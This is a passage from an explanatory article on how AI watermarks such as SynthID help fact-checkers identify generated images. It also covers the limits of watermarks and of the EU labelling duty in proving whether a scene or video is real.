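Google and OpenAI were marking images anyway, and this helped fact-checkers in October. Both use SynthID, an invisible watermark that remains when somebody copies the image. Full Fact found it in the Pink Panther images, and its *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) reports it in another popular fake. A watermark can quickly show that an AI tool produced or edited an image, even after people have removed the caption that said so.

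But an AI watermark does not always show that the scene is invented. Maldita.es found a Google watermark in one version of the couple's picture and an OpenAI watermark in another, larger version. Somebody may have put the original through a second program. A genuine photograph of a riot could also get a watermark if somebody used AI to sharpen it. An official could then truthfully say that the picture carried an AI watermark and mislead people into thinking that the riot had not happened.

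A missing watermark proves even less, because some tools add none and people may manage to remove it. The real videos from Los Angeles and Madrid would pass any test for AI, although their captions were false. Labels on other videos may even make such videos more convincing. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, which they called the "implied truth effect".

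The labelling duty also does not cover claims that a real, unlabelled video is fake. To rebut such a claim, the person who filmed the video needs evidence of where it came from, such as the original file, recordings from other angles, or a digital signature the camera added during filming. Article 50 does not require cameras to add these signatures.

The duty would not have settled the argument in Gabon even if it had applied there. Investigators would have found no AI mark on the New Year address, and anyone who thought the government was hiding the president's death would have assumed it had used a tool that left no mark.
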